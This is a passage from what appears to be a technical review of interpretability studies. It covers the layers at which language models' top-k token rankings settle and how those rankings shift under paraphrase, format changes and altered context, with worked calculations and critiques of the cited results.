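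Chen and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They call a token "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. Answers with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but two of the 32 correlations were negative, and each was based on only five groups of answers.

The two findings are compatible. Rathi compared single words with one human text, where a late change mostly means that the word is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues compared whole answers to mathematics and science questions, where a larger share of tokens that settle late may mean that more of the text is actual calculation. Neither result shows that late settling is generally a sign of error or of careful reasoning.

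### The Hard Decision Layer

Multiple-choice questions give the clearest evidence of a ranking settling at a particular depth. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens to rank only the four answer letters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They define the Hard Decision Layer as the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. If the letters were ranked randomly, the answer's average rank would be 2.5.

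| Model and dataset | Decision layer | Mean rank one layer earlier | Mean rank at the decision layer | Accuracy at the decision layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 40% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 63% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 18 of 32 | 2.72 | 1.97 | 45% | 59% |

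At this layer in Qwen, the eventual answer had a mean rank of 1.01 over 100 questions, so it must have ranked first on 99 of them and second on the other. The layer was the same for everyday questions and for the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA.

In Llama, it is hard to call this a decision. On MMLU-Pro, the standard deviation of the rank at layer 18 was 1.05, which together with the mean narrows down how many questions the model can have settled. Let n1 to n4 be the numbers of questions on which the eventual answer ranked first to fourth:

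```
n2 + 2·n3 + 3·n4 = 97                    (from the mean, 1.97)
n2 + 4·n3 + 9·n4 ≈ 204                   (from the mean and standard deviation)
so n1 ≈ 57 − n4, with n4 between about 4 and 18
```

The eventual answer therefore ranked first on only 39 to 53 of the 100 questions. This can't be seen from the definition, because any falling curve has a steepest step. The mean rank improved by 0.75 at the decision layer and by another 0.97 afterwards, reaching 1 at the last layer, where the eventual answer ranks first by definition.

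Even if the average rank stayed flat after the decision layer, individual rankings could still be changing. Suppose that at every layer the eventual answer ranks first on 80 questions and second on 20. The mean is always 1.2, but if the 20 questions are different at each of five layers, the leading letter has changed at some point on all 100. Only a mean very close to 1, like Qwen's, leaves little room for such changes. Measuring them directly requires the saturation layer of first place for each question, which can't be calculated from average ranks.

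#### Labels, fine-tuning and free text

Changing the answer labels didn't change the decision layer, but it did affect how close accuracy at that layer was to its final value. On the QASC dataset, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was 70 per cent with letters and 73 per cent with the numerals 1 to 4, both within 2 points of the final figure. With Roman numerals it was 57 per cent and rose another 20 points over the remaining layers. Using three or five options instead of four didn't change the decision layer either.

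Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on each dataset, and the decision layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. They describe it as invariant, but for Llama on SuperGPQA it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the same layer as on Llama's other three datasets. The original value of 23 may be noise from a small sample.

The invariance may also reflect the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of changing all the weights freely. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on puzzles about family relations. With LoRA, answers became readable at about the same depth as in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models. Full fine-tuning made them readable much earlier, especially in the larger models, though it also destroyed the models' general language ability. The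 architecture therefore does not fix the depth at which an answer appears.

In the test on mathematical word problems, Qwen's top token also stabilized around layer 25, but less sharply. The plots for this test omit a token at layers where it ranks outside the top ten. If the averages also exclude those cases, they make the ranks look closer to the top and steadier than they were.

### Stages of inference

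In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models and compared the output with that of the intact model. When the changes were outside the first and last layers, the models mostly kept their predictions, and the paper reports retained top-1 accuracy of 72 to 95 per cent. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

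From this and other measurements on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up information about meaning, with little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle of the network, many components jointly turn that information into candidate tokens.
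4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress leftover candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

A ranking would start to settle in the third stage. Around the midpoint of the model, the logit lens's distribution begins to narrow and approach the final one. Neurons that promote particular tokens also appear there and are most common at about 85 per cent of the depth. After that, neurons that suppress particular tokens predominate. Lad and colleagues found these neurons from the model's weights, so the neuron evidence does not depend on interpreting intermediate states correctly.

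The lack of progress in the second stage is less certain because the evidence for it comes from the logit lens, and trained lenses show the prediction improving from the first layers on. The deletion results don't show early settling either. A model can lose a middle layer and still produce the same top token, even if that token ranked far below first at that layer, because later layers can compensate. Lad and colleagues describe the stage boundaries as approximate and the stages as averages that individual tokens need not follow.

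Gupta and colleagues found a similar division without using a lens, by moving states between tasks. They took the state from a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. By the later layers, the state had fixed the set of possible answers.

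### Why the studies give different depths

| Study | Lens | What it follows | When it counts as settled | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | tuned | the model's final top token | first time in first place | about layer 5 (determiners) to 20 (content words) of 32 |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | logit | four answer letters | steepest improvement in mean rank | mostly 56–80% |
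| Rathi | logit | the true next word | same exact rank for five layers | layer 22 to 28 of 28 |
| Curth and colleagues | logit | fourteen words for relatives | high total probability for these words | about two thirds |

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the tuned lens and the logit lens to the same states of a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens. Top-1 accuracy is 9.7 per cent at layer 1 with the tuned lens, a level the logit lens reaches only at layer 6. By layer 8, the logit lens is only about one layer behind, and at the last layer the two agree. The choice of lens can thus shift an early accuracy milestone by almost half the network while barely affecting a late one.

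Before the Hard Decision Layer, the letters' order was close to random. The model may not have begun to choose, or its choice may not yet have been readable with the logit lens. Curth and colleagues found that the logit lens starts to return sensible words at a similar depth within each model family but at different depths across families, with Qwen2.5 among the latest. Some of the gap between Qwen's layer 25 and Llama's layer 18 could therefore come from when the lens starts to work in each model. Applying a tuned lens to the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

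How early rankings settle also depends heavily on which tokens are compared. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove up to 44 per cent of Llama's layers and keep competitive accuracy, although their own figures imply a loss of 14 to 17 points on three of the four datasets. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, report much smaller savings for a closely related model, Llama3-8B. They let each token exit once its logits over the whole vocabulary were similar enough to the final ones, which they computed in advance. With at most 5 points of accuracy lost on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this skipped 0.18 per cent of the layers. Matching the scores of the entire vocabulary is much harder than keeping one answer letter ahead of three others.

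Wei and colleagues also measured how many of the final top ten tokens were in each layer's own top ten. In Llama2-7B, similarity to the final layer rose early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low for most of the network and climbed steeply near the end, so rankings in newer models are probably less settled than results from older models suggest. In GPT-OSS-20B, the logits as a whole were similar to the final ones at every layer while the top ten kept changing. Wei and colleagues attribute this to tokens with similar scores swapping ranks. Similarity over the whole vocabulary also mostly reflects tokens with almost no chance of coming next.

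Difficulty has a smaller effect, at least within one model. In the family puzzles, some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, began to find the answer several layers earlier when the chain of relations was short. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

The definition of "settled" matters most when a token reaches first place and then loses it. *Darkness Visible* reports the share of tokens that first become correct at each layer as "first lock-in". The shares up to layer 8 add up to 34.3 per cent, but only 29.7 per cent of tokens are correct at layer 8, so roughly one in seven of the tokens that had "locked in" was wrong again by then. Chen and colleagues also count the first arrival. They call their rule strict, but it keeps the smallest divergence seen so far, so a prediction that comes close to the final distribution and then moves away still counts as settled from the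 layer where it first came close.

Curth and colleagues report an extreme case. On puzzles with ten family relations, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50 per cent of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10 per cent at the last layer, where a run of underscores often ranked first instead. They suspect this happened because the prompts did not use the model's chat format. A rule that records the first layer at which an answer reaches first place would put many of these answers in the middle of the network, and a ranking of only the fourteen relation words would omit the underscores that replaced them.

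## What rewording and changed context do to the rankings

A ranking that settles early for one prompt can settle on a different token when the question is reworded. Most of the evidence on this concerns final answers. In 2024, two groups proposed metrics, PromptSensiScore and POSIX, to measure how much a model's output varies between prompts with the same meaning.

Stronger models' answers vary less when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), 60 per cent of Llama-3-8B's answers to paraphrases of a question matched its most common answer, compared with 98 per cent for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave two or more different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of benchmark questions when the wording changed.

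A model's final answer shows only its top-ranked option. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) also compared the order of all the answer options across paraphrases, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.2 for every model except the base version of Qwen-7B, which scored above 0.73. Yet Qwen's probabilities changed more between paraphrases than those of some models with weak correlations, with a KL divergence above 0.5 for Qwen and below 0.15 for those models. A model that gives all the options nearly equal probability would combine a weak correlation with a low KL divergence, because tiny changes in probability could reorder the options.

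Few published studies compare whole top-k lists across paraphrases layer by layer. The closest experiments track the top token, the margin between two tokens or the hidden state, so they give only indirect evidence of how stable the rankings are under rewording.

### Which position to compare

To measure wording stability, one first has to choose where in each prompt to read the list, since paraphrases differ in length and their tokens don't line up by position. The last token of the prompt is usually the best choice, because the list there is the model's prediction for the first token of its answer.

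Comparing rankings at the end of the prompt works only if the answer starts right away. If one wording leads to "Jupiter" and another to "The largest planet is Jupiter", the comparison is between "Jupiter" and "The", which looks like a disagreement even though the answers are the same. Ending every prompt with the same few words, such as "Answer:", avoids this problem. The shared ending also makes the lists more alike, so any control prompts need it too.

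Rankings are harder to compare across rewordings when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because each run produces different text. The top-k lists at the answer then reflect that text as well as the wording of the prompt.

### Keeping the meaning and the answer fixed

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives useful rules for generating paraphrases. Each paraphrase must keep the question's truth conditions, add no sub-questions, and keep the key answer in the same written form. The last rule matters for token rankings because "UK" and "United Kingdom" begin with different tokens.

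Researchers still have to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase questions so that the meaning stays the same but another model answers wrongly. DeepSeek-V3, which they used to judge whether the meaning was the same, accepted 87 per cent of the paraphrases of one dataset. Two other AI judges accepted 84 and 86 per cent, and human annotators accepted 83 per cent on a sample of 100 questions.

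These totals are close, but two judges can accept the same share of paraphrases while disagreeing about which ones. Misjudged paraphrases are also likely to be more common among the failures than in the whole sample. The training rewarded paraphrases that passed the judge and led to a wrong answer, and one way to do both is to change the meaning in a way the judge misses. Human checks should therefore concentrate on the failures.

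With that caveat, the failure rates are high. Of the SimpleQuestions items that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, it got 40 per cent wrong after a single paraphrase and 87 per cent wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. The figures for GPT-5 were 10 and 26 per cent.

### Varying the format separately

The final instruction in a prompt determines what kind of token can rank first. A prompt ending in "answer with a letter" and one ending in "answer with a word" can therefore produce top-k lists with no tokens in common, even when the model picks the same option. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's use of Roman numerals, which lowered accuracy at the decision layer, is a milder case of the same problem.

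A new format can also change the model's verdict. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how many layers such instructions alter. They ran the same 100 queries with 20 different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. At each layer, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the states with those from a run without a system prompt. CKA is 1 when the states of a text's tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both runs. They counted a layer as altered if its CKA fell below 0.95. Across 14 models, instructions about output format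 altered 44.5 per cent of layers on average, while minimal instructions altered 4.9 per cent.

With identical prompts, the score averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the average (the paper says 300), still a wide margin. However, CKA ignores rotations of the states, and a rotated state can produce completely different logits, so a layer that counts as unaltered may still have a different top-k list.

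*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared the effects of the prompt template and the question by combining 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. The template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did in every model except two versions of GPT-2. This doesn't quite show that templates matter more for the ranking, because a template that raises every logit by the same amount adds variation without changing the tokens' order or probabilities. Repeating the analysis on the difference between two tokens' logits would remove this effect.

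The practical solution is to cross wording with format, so that three wordings and three formats give nine prompts. Wording stability is then measured only between prompts with the same format. Comparisons between formats need an extra step, such as replacing each letter with the option it stands for.

### A ceiling, a floor and a reversed meaning

Suppose two paraphrases have an overlap of 0.6 at some layer. Whether that is high depends on how similar the lists are when almost nothing changes and when the question is a different one. The following set of prompts supplies both reference points, along with a third control:

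| Prompt | Expected answer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The largest planet in the Solar System is | Jupiter | original |
| The largest planet in our Solar System is | Jupiter | trivial edit (ceiling) |
| Of all the planets that orbit the Sun, the biggest is | Jupiter | paraphrase |
| The smallest planet in the Solar System is | Mercury | reversed meaning |
| The planet named after the Roman goddess of love is | Venus | different question, same kind of answer (floor) |

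Running the original prompt twice would make a poor ceiling, because the lists would be identical apart from numerical noise. A trivial edit is better, but even an edit that seems trivial to a reader may affect the model substantially. Liu and Chu found that typos moved the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B further than stray spaces and punctuation did, which in turn moved it further than replacing one to three words with synonyms. They attribute the effect of typos to tokenization, because the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into different tokens. The edit for the ceiling should therefore leave nearly all the tokens unchanged.

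A random prompt sets the floor too low. The kettle prompt would share almost no tokens with a question about planets, so any paraphrase would look stable by comparison. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a study of AI-written stories, addresses a similar problem by comparing each prompt with the three most similar but distinct prompts in its collection. According to the study, similar meaning does not make two tasks equivalent. For token rankings, it is safer to match prompts by the kind of answer first and the topic second.

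The two reference points put the paraphrase on a common scale:

```
relative similarity = (paraphrase similarity − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

A value near 1 means that rewording changes the list no more than a trivial edit does, and a value near 0 means that it changes the list as much as asking something else. The reversed prompt goes into the same formula. It has most of its words in common with the original but a different answer, so it shows whether the lists follow the wording or the meaning. Here are some invented overlaps with the original's list:

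| Prompt | Layer 12 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reversed meaning | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Different question | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At layer 12, the paraphrase has a relative similarity of 0.17 and the reversed prompt 0.83, so the list depends mostly on the prompt's words. At layer 30, the paraphrase has a relative similarity of 0.75 and the reversed prompt 0. Testing only near-copies of the original prompt would have made the ranking look highly stable at both layers.

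The formula becomes unreliable when the ceiling and the floor are close together, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies noise. This will happen wherever a lens returns the same meaningless token for every prompt, as the logit lens did with "Krie" in Ministral-3-8B. The reversed edit also has to change the expected answer, not just the meaning. "She put the kettle on but did not make a cup of" reverses the meaning of the kettle prompt, but "tea" is still the obvious next word.

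#### The same controls applied to circuits

Feldhus and colleagues used controls of this kind on circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that account for most of a particular behaviour. They traced the circuits that models use to rate texts and measured the Jaccard similarity of the most important connections. The ceiling was 65 to 80 per cent, from circuits traced on two halves of the same data, and the floor was 24 to 49 per cent, from circuits for different rating tasks. Random sets of connections overlapped by only 0.7 to 5 per cent, so using them would have set the floor far too low.

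Rewording the instruction had little effect on the circuits found in Qwen2.5-7B. In the test on whether one sentence follows from another, the original and reworded circuits overlapped by 75 per cent at 200 connections, about as much as circuits found on two halves of the data. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Premise:" to "Statement A:", the overlap fell to 52 per cent. In the worst case, on sentence similarity with 50 connections, it was 18 per cent, below the floor.

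The results also show that a ceiling estimated from two halves of the data can be too low. For Gemma-3-12B on grammaticality ratings, the circuits from reworded prompts overlapped with the originals by 56 per cent at 100 connections, while those from the two halves overlapped by only 35 per cent. Each half contains fewer examples, so its circuit is noisier. A ceiling should be estimated from as much data as the comparison it limits.

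These percentages describe connections between components, so they can't be used as reference values for lists of tokens. A model could use the same circuit for two prompts and produce different answers.

### How long the influence of shared words lasts

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, applied the reversed-meaning test to hidden states at every layer. Each test item has an anchor sentence a, a paraphrase p and a distractor r that has many words in common with the anchor but a different meaning. With d as the distance between two states, scaled to equal length, a layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair:

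```
d(a, p) < d(a, r)   and   d(a, p) < d(p, r)
```

If the three distances came in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time.

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the influence of shared words weakened in the later layers but never disappeared. The last token's state barely improved at separating paraphrases from distractors through the middle of the network, and became more reliable only near the end. Instruction-tuned models did no better than their base versions up to about mid-depth. Failures stayed common even in the upper layers on the harder of the two datasets, where the distractors change an attribute such as colour or swap who does what to whom. Embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, were nearly perfect on the easier dataset but still struggled with these edits.

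Averaging the states of all the tokens in a sentence usually gave better results than using only the last token's state. Averaging doesn't help with rankings, because the model never decodes such an average, so a top-k list read from it would not be a prediction.

The distances between states don't directly measure similarity between lists either, since a model may distinguish "largest" from "smallest" in its output even when the two states are close. The same test can be applied to lists by replacing the distances with a list similarity s and requiring s(a, p) to be higher than both s(a, r) and s(p, r). It needs a rule for ties, which will be common in short lists.

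*Semantic Gravity Wells* found that a word can still rank first at the output when the prompt tells the model not to use it. The study compared prompts with and without this instruction, using the logit lens to track the forbidden word's probability through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the probability was near zero with either prompt. When the model obeyed, the probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell. When the model failed on prompts that called strongly for the word, the probability kept rising and reached 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the instruction. In those failures, the word usually ranked first with or without the instruction.

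### Early differences and late shifts

When a paraphrase leads to a different answer, the change must begin at some layer. Yu and colleagues looked for it by applying a method like the logit lens to the original and reworded questions. At each layer they computed

```
log p(first token of the correct answer) − log p(first token of the wrong answer)
```

where the wrong answer is the one the model gave to the paraphrase. They show three cases. Two are paraphrases of the same question, whose answer is "Greek", and the model answered "film" to one and "English" to the other. In the third, it replaced "spanish" with "unknown". In all three, the original and the paraphrase differed little through the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the original increasingly favoured the correct token and the paraphrase moved towards the wrong one.

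Yu and colleagues present the plots as diagnostic evidence of late shifts in preference "rather than as causal proof". The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the two tokens come from the model's final answers. The difference between them therefore has to end up positive for the original and negative for the paraphrase, and only its timing is informative. The timing may also partly reflect the readout, because the logit lens becomes readable late in Qwen2.5, the model family Yu and colleagues used.

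Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, found differences much earlier. They edited 677 mathematical word problems by either changing the characters' names or rewriting the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the top token differed between the two versions. They counted a pair as flipped if the model solved the original but not the edited version.

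| Model | Pairs flipped | First different layer, flipped pairs | First different layer, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 45.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 33.5% | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 28.8% | 17.2 | 19.5 |

The last two columns differ by only about two layers. The first layer where the top tokens differed predicted which pairs would flip with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Pairs that did not flip also tended to have different top tokens at some layer, so a temporary difference is not a sign of failure. Many of the early differences probably involve tokens that mean little, since the logit lens is unreliable at these depths. Han and colleagues' formula for the logit lens also omits the final normalization, which can affect the order of the tokens.

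The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Han and colleagues recorded any change of top token, while Yu and colleagues tracked the margin between two particular answers. An edit can easily change the top-ranked tokens in early layers, long before the eventual answers reach the top.

Other evidence suggests that the cause of a flip can be present before the answers diverge. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined MedGemma 4B, a 34-layer model that answers questions about medical images, and found an internal feature that responds to how a prompt frames its question. The feature's activity at layer 17 was the best predictor of which paraphrases would change the answer, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. This is one feature in one model, and other features may have carried the information by layer 25, so the lower value there does not mean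 the information was gone.

Han and colleagues also copied hidden states from the original run into the edited run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two differed. This restored the correct answer for 43 of 60 flipped problems in Llama-3-8B, but for only 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures in the last two models are spread across many layers, but misaligned positions may be a simpler explanation. Copying the states at every differing position in the first layer should come close to restoring the original prompt, and with it the original answer. A success rate of zero therefore suggests that the positions did not line up, which can easily happen when "$5" becomes "5 dollars" and every later word shifts.

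Distances between states are also hard to interpret. Liu and Chu found that the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B, and concluded that language models push such prompts apart. But residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. Measuring the angle would show how much of the growth is real divergence.

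#### Five wordings of a counting task

Rankings that agree across wordings in a late layer can still differ at the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B the same counting task in five wordings. The correct answer was 10. For each wording, the table shows the number ranked highest under the logit lens just before layer 26 of this 28-layer model and its final answer.

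| Wording | Top number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 |

Four of the ten pairs of wordings agree before layer 26, and two agree in their answers. Only one pair, the last two wordings, agrees in both. With the original wording, the correct number was ranked highest two or three layers before the end, but not at the end.

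### Moving the answer within a longer context

Researchers can also change the context around a question without rewording the question. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave the 12-layer GPT-2 a question with a context of either three documents (about 512 tokens) or five (about 1,024). Only one document in each context answered the question, and Kongmanee varied that document's position.

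GPT-2 was most accurate when that document came first or last. Under the logit lens, the correct token first reached the top rank at a similar depth wherever the document was, usually in the middle or later layers. But when the document was in the middle of a long context, the token took many more layers to reach its saturation layer, the layer from which it stayed at the top. A study that recorded only when the token first reached the top would therefore have found almost no effect of context.

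The result is preliminary and comes from one small model. Moving the relevant document also changes its distance from the question and puts a different document next to the question. Shuffling only the irrelevant documents would show how much the saturation layer varies when the answer's position is fixed, and would serve as the ceiling for this experiment.

### Group pressure and the choice of k

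*Silent Dissent* reports that the fact behind a model's original answer can remain readable after the context changes that answer. The study uses questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. The model first answers alone. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. When the model adopts the wrong answer, the researchers apply the Jacobian lens at the position where the second answer begins and look for the intermediate entity (here Spain), which nobody has mentioned.

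They measured retention as the share of cases in which this entity ranked in the top k, minus the same share for an unrelated entity of the same kind, averaged over a set of layers chosen in advance. The unrelated entity acts as a floor. The outcome depends heavily on k:

| Model | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
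| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Someone looking only at the top ten tokens would conclude that Qwen3.5-4B mostly dropped the premise and that the other models dropped it entirely, while someone looking at the top hundred would conclude that Qwen3.5-4B almost always kept it. The researchers originally chose k = 10, but no layer met their criteria at that setting on their development data, so they switched to k = 100 before running any of the tests.

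The drop from 0.85 to 0.70 in Qwen3.5-4B occurs because the measure subtracts the unrelated entity's share from the original entity's share. An entity in the top 100 is also in the top 500, so the original entity's share can't have fallen below 0.85, and the unrelated entity's share must have risen to at least 0.15. A larger k includes more unrelated tokens along with more of the signal.

Comparing the two ranks directly avoids the choice. The lens ranked the original entity above the unrelated one in all four models, by an average factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B and 3 to 7 in the others. This supports the claim that the premise stays readable, though the original entity still ranked far from the top in most of the models.

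The model's first answer was still in the context, and "Madrid" could have kept "Spain" readable, so the researchers repeated the test with that answer hidden. Retention at k = 100 was then 0.43 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.25 and 0.37 in the other three models. The models can therefore work out the premise from the question alone. With the answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B also gave in on 89 per cent of questions instead of 8 per cent, so the retention figures for the two versions come from very different sets of questions.

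A low reading is harder to interpret than a high one. When a coordinator simply told the models which answer to report, retention was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the others. The models did not need to work out the premise, so one cannot tell from its absence whether the group had persuaded them.

To test whether the premise still mattered, the researchers added the original entity's direction to the state. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they added an unrelated entity's direction. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B, where the figures were 19 and 9 per cent. In Gemma, where the premise was about as readable as in Qwen3.6-27B, adding the original entity's direction worked no better than adding the unrelated one.

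## What later layers still do after the ranking has settled

Every place in a top-k list can reach its saturation layer well before the final layer. The remaining layers still add vectors to the residual stream, which can change the tokens' probabilities and the order of tokens ranked below the top k. These additions also affect what later positions in the text can receive through attention.

### Why a list can stand still while the state moves

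In a model without output biases or normalization offsets, token a leads token b under the logit lens when u · h is positive, where h is the state and u is the weighted difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. If the next layer adds a vector f, token a stays ahead as long as

```
u · (h + f) > 0
```

An ordered top-ten list needs nine such conditions for the neighbouring pairs, plus one for each token outside the list, comparing it with the tenth-place token. Any part of f orthogonal to all these difference vectors does not change the list. The rest of f changes the list only if it cancels one of the leads.

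The conditions are linear in the state, so if two states give the same list, their sum does too. Adding f to h therefore cannot change the list if f gives the same list as h when read through the lens, no matter how long f is.

As an invented example, let the state have three entries. The first gives the score for "tea", the second gives the score for "coffee", and neither token's row reads the third. Normalization divides both scores by the root mean square of the entries. The state starts at (3, 2, 0), where "tea" leads by 0.48, and three layers then add their updates in turn:

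| Update | Length compared with the state | Turn of the state | Lead of "tea" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 6) | 166% | 59° | 0.25 |
| (3, 2, 6) | 100% | 0° | 0.25 |
| (−1.1, 1.1, 0) | 11% | 6.4° | −0.02 |

The first update is longer than the state and changes its direction a lot, but "tea" stays in first place. Its lead halves because the new third entry raises the root mean square. The second update doubles the vector, and normalization cancels the doubling. The third update is the shortest, but it puts "coffee" ahead.

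### How much a small update can do

An update that is r times as long as the state turns the state by at most arcsin(r), so the same update can turn a longer state less. For example, an update of length 5 can turn a state of length 50 by up to 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 100 by at most 2.9 degrees.

It is tempting to conclude that 2.9 degrees is too little to affect the ranking. In a state with d entries, however, the effect on the margin between two tokens is approximately

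```
change in margin ≈ √d · ‖u‖ · r · cos(angle between f and u)
```

Suppose d is 4,096 and u has length 1. A 5 per cent update along u changes the margin by about 3.2, enough to overturn a lead of 2.5. An update of the same length in a random direction typically changes the margin by about 0.05, which is smaller by a factor of 64, the square root of d. Training shapes the directions in which layers write, so the length of an update is a poor guide to whether the list will change.

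### The growing residual stream

Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 blog post, measured this in a range of models. In GPT-2 XL, the vector grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. If later layers leave a contribution from layer 5 unchanged, then by layer 41 it is only about a fifth as large, relative to the whole vector, as it was at layer 5.

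The post's favoured explanation is that a layer receives only the normalized state, which makes it hard to subtract the exact amount needed to erase something. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so the old information becomes smaller by comparison.

In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks grew at about the same rate as the residual stream, although attention seemed to fall behind from around layer 30. For much of the network, then, later layers could change the state's direction about as much as earlier ones. If the outputs had kept a fixed length, the ranking would gradually have stopped changing as the stream grew.

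Growth also sets a minimum size for the updates, because a vector cannot become 4.5 per cent longer unless the layer's contributions together are at least 4.5 per cent as long as it is. An update of exactly that length would have to point along the state and would not turn it. An update at right angles to the state would have to be 30 per cent as long to produce the same growth, and would turn the state by 17 degrees. The post found that contributions of the measured sizes would produce far too little growth if they were unrelated to the existing state, so some of what the layers write must point along the state, and that part lengthens the vector without turning it.

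The pattern has exceptions. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream got shorter at some depths, and in the smallest GPT-2 models it grew faster than exponentially. The first position in a text often followed its own irregular curve, so averages that include it can be misleading.

### Late updates in Llama 3.1 70B

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream it is added to. Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten school-level mathematics problems. This relative size was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

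The direction of the layers' contributions changed at about the same depth. Through most of the first half, the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream was negative, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing existing information. From the middle onward it was positive, which suggests that the layers strengthen what is already there. The researchers point out that a layer can erase one thing, strengthen another and add something new, but cosine similarity combines these into one score, so the new part may not show.

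The top-k list seems to have been moving towards its final form during these smaller, more aligned updates. Under the logit lens, the overlap between each layer's top five tokens and the final top five began to rise sharply at the same midpoint, and the KL divergence from the final distribution began to fall. Some of the rise may occur only because the logit lens starts to work there. Even so, the result does not support the idea that small updates mean a stable list.

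Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of the layers after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers seem to adjust the output mostly independently of each other.

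#### Adjusting confidence without changing the order

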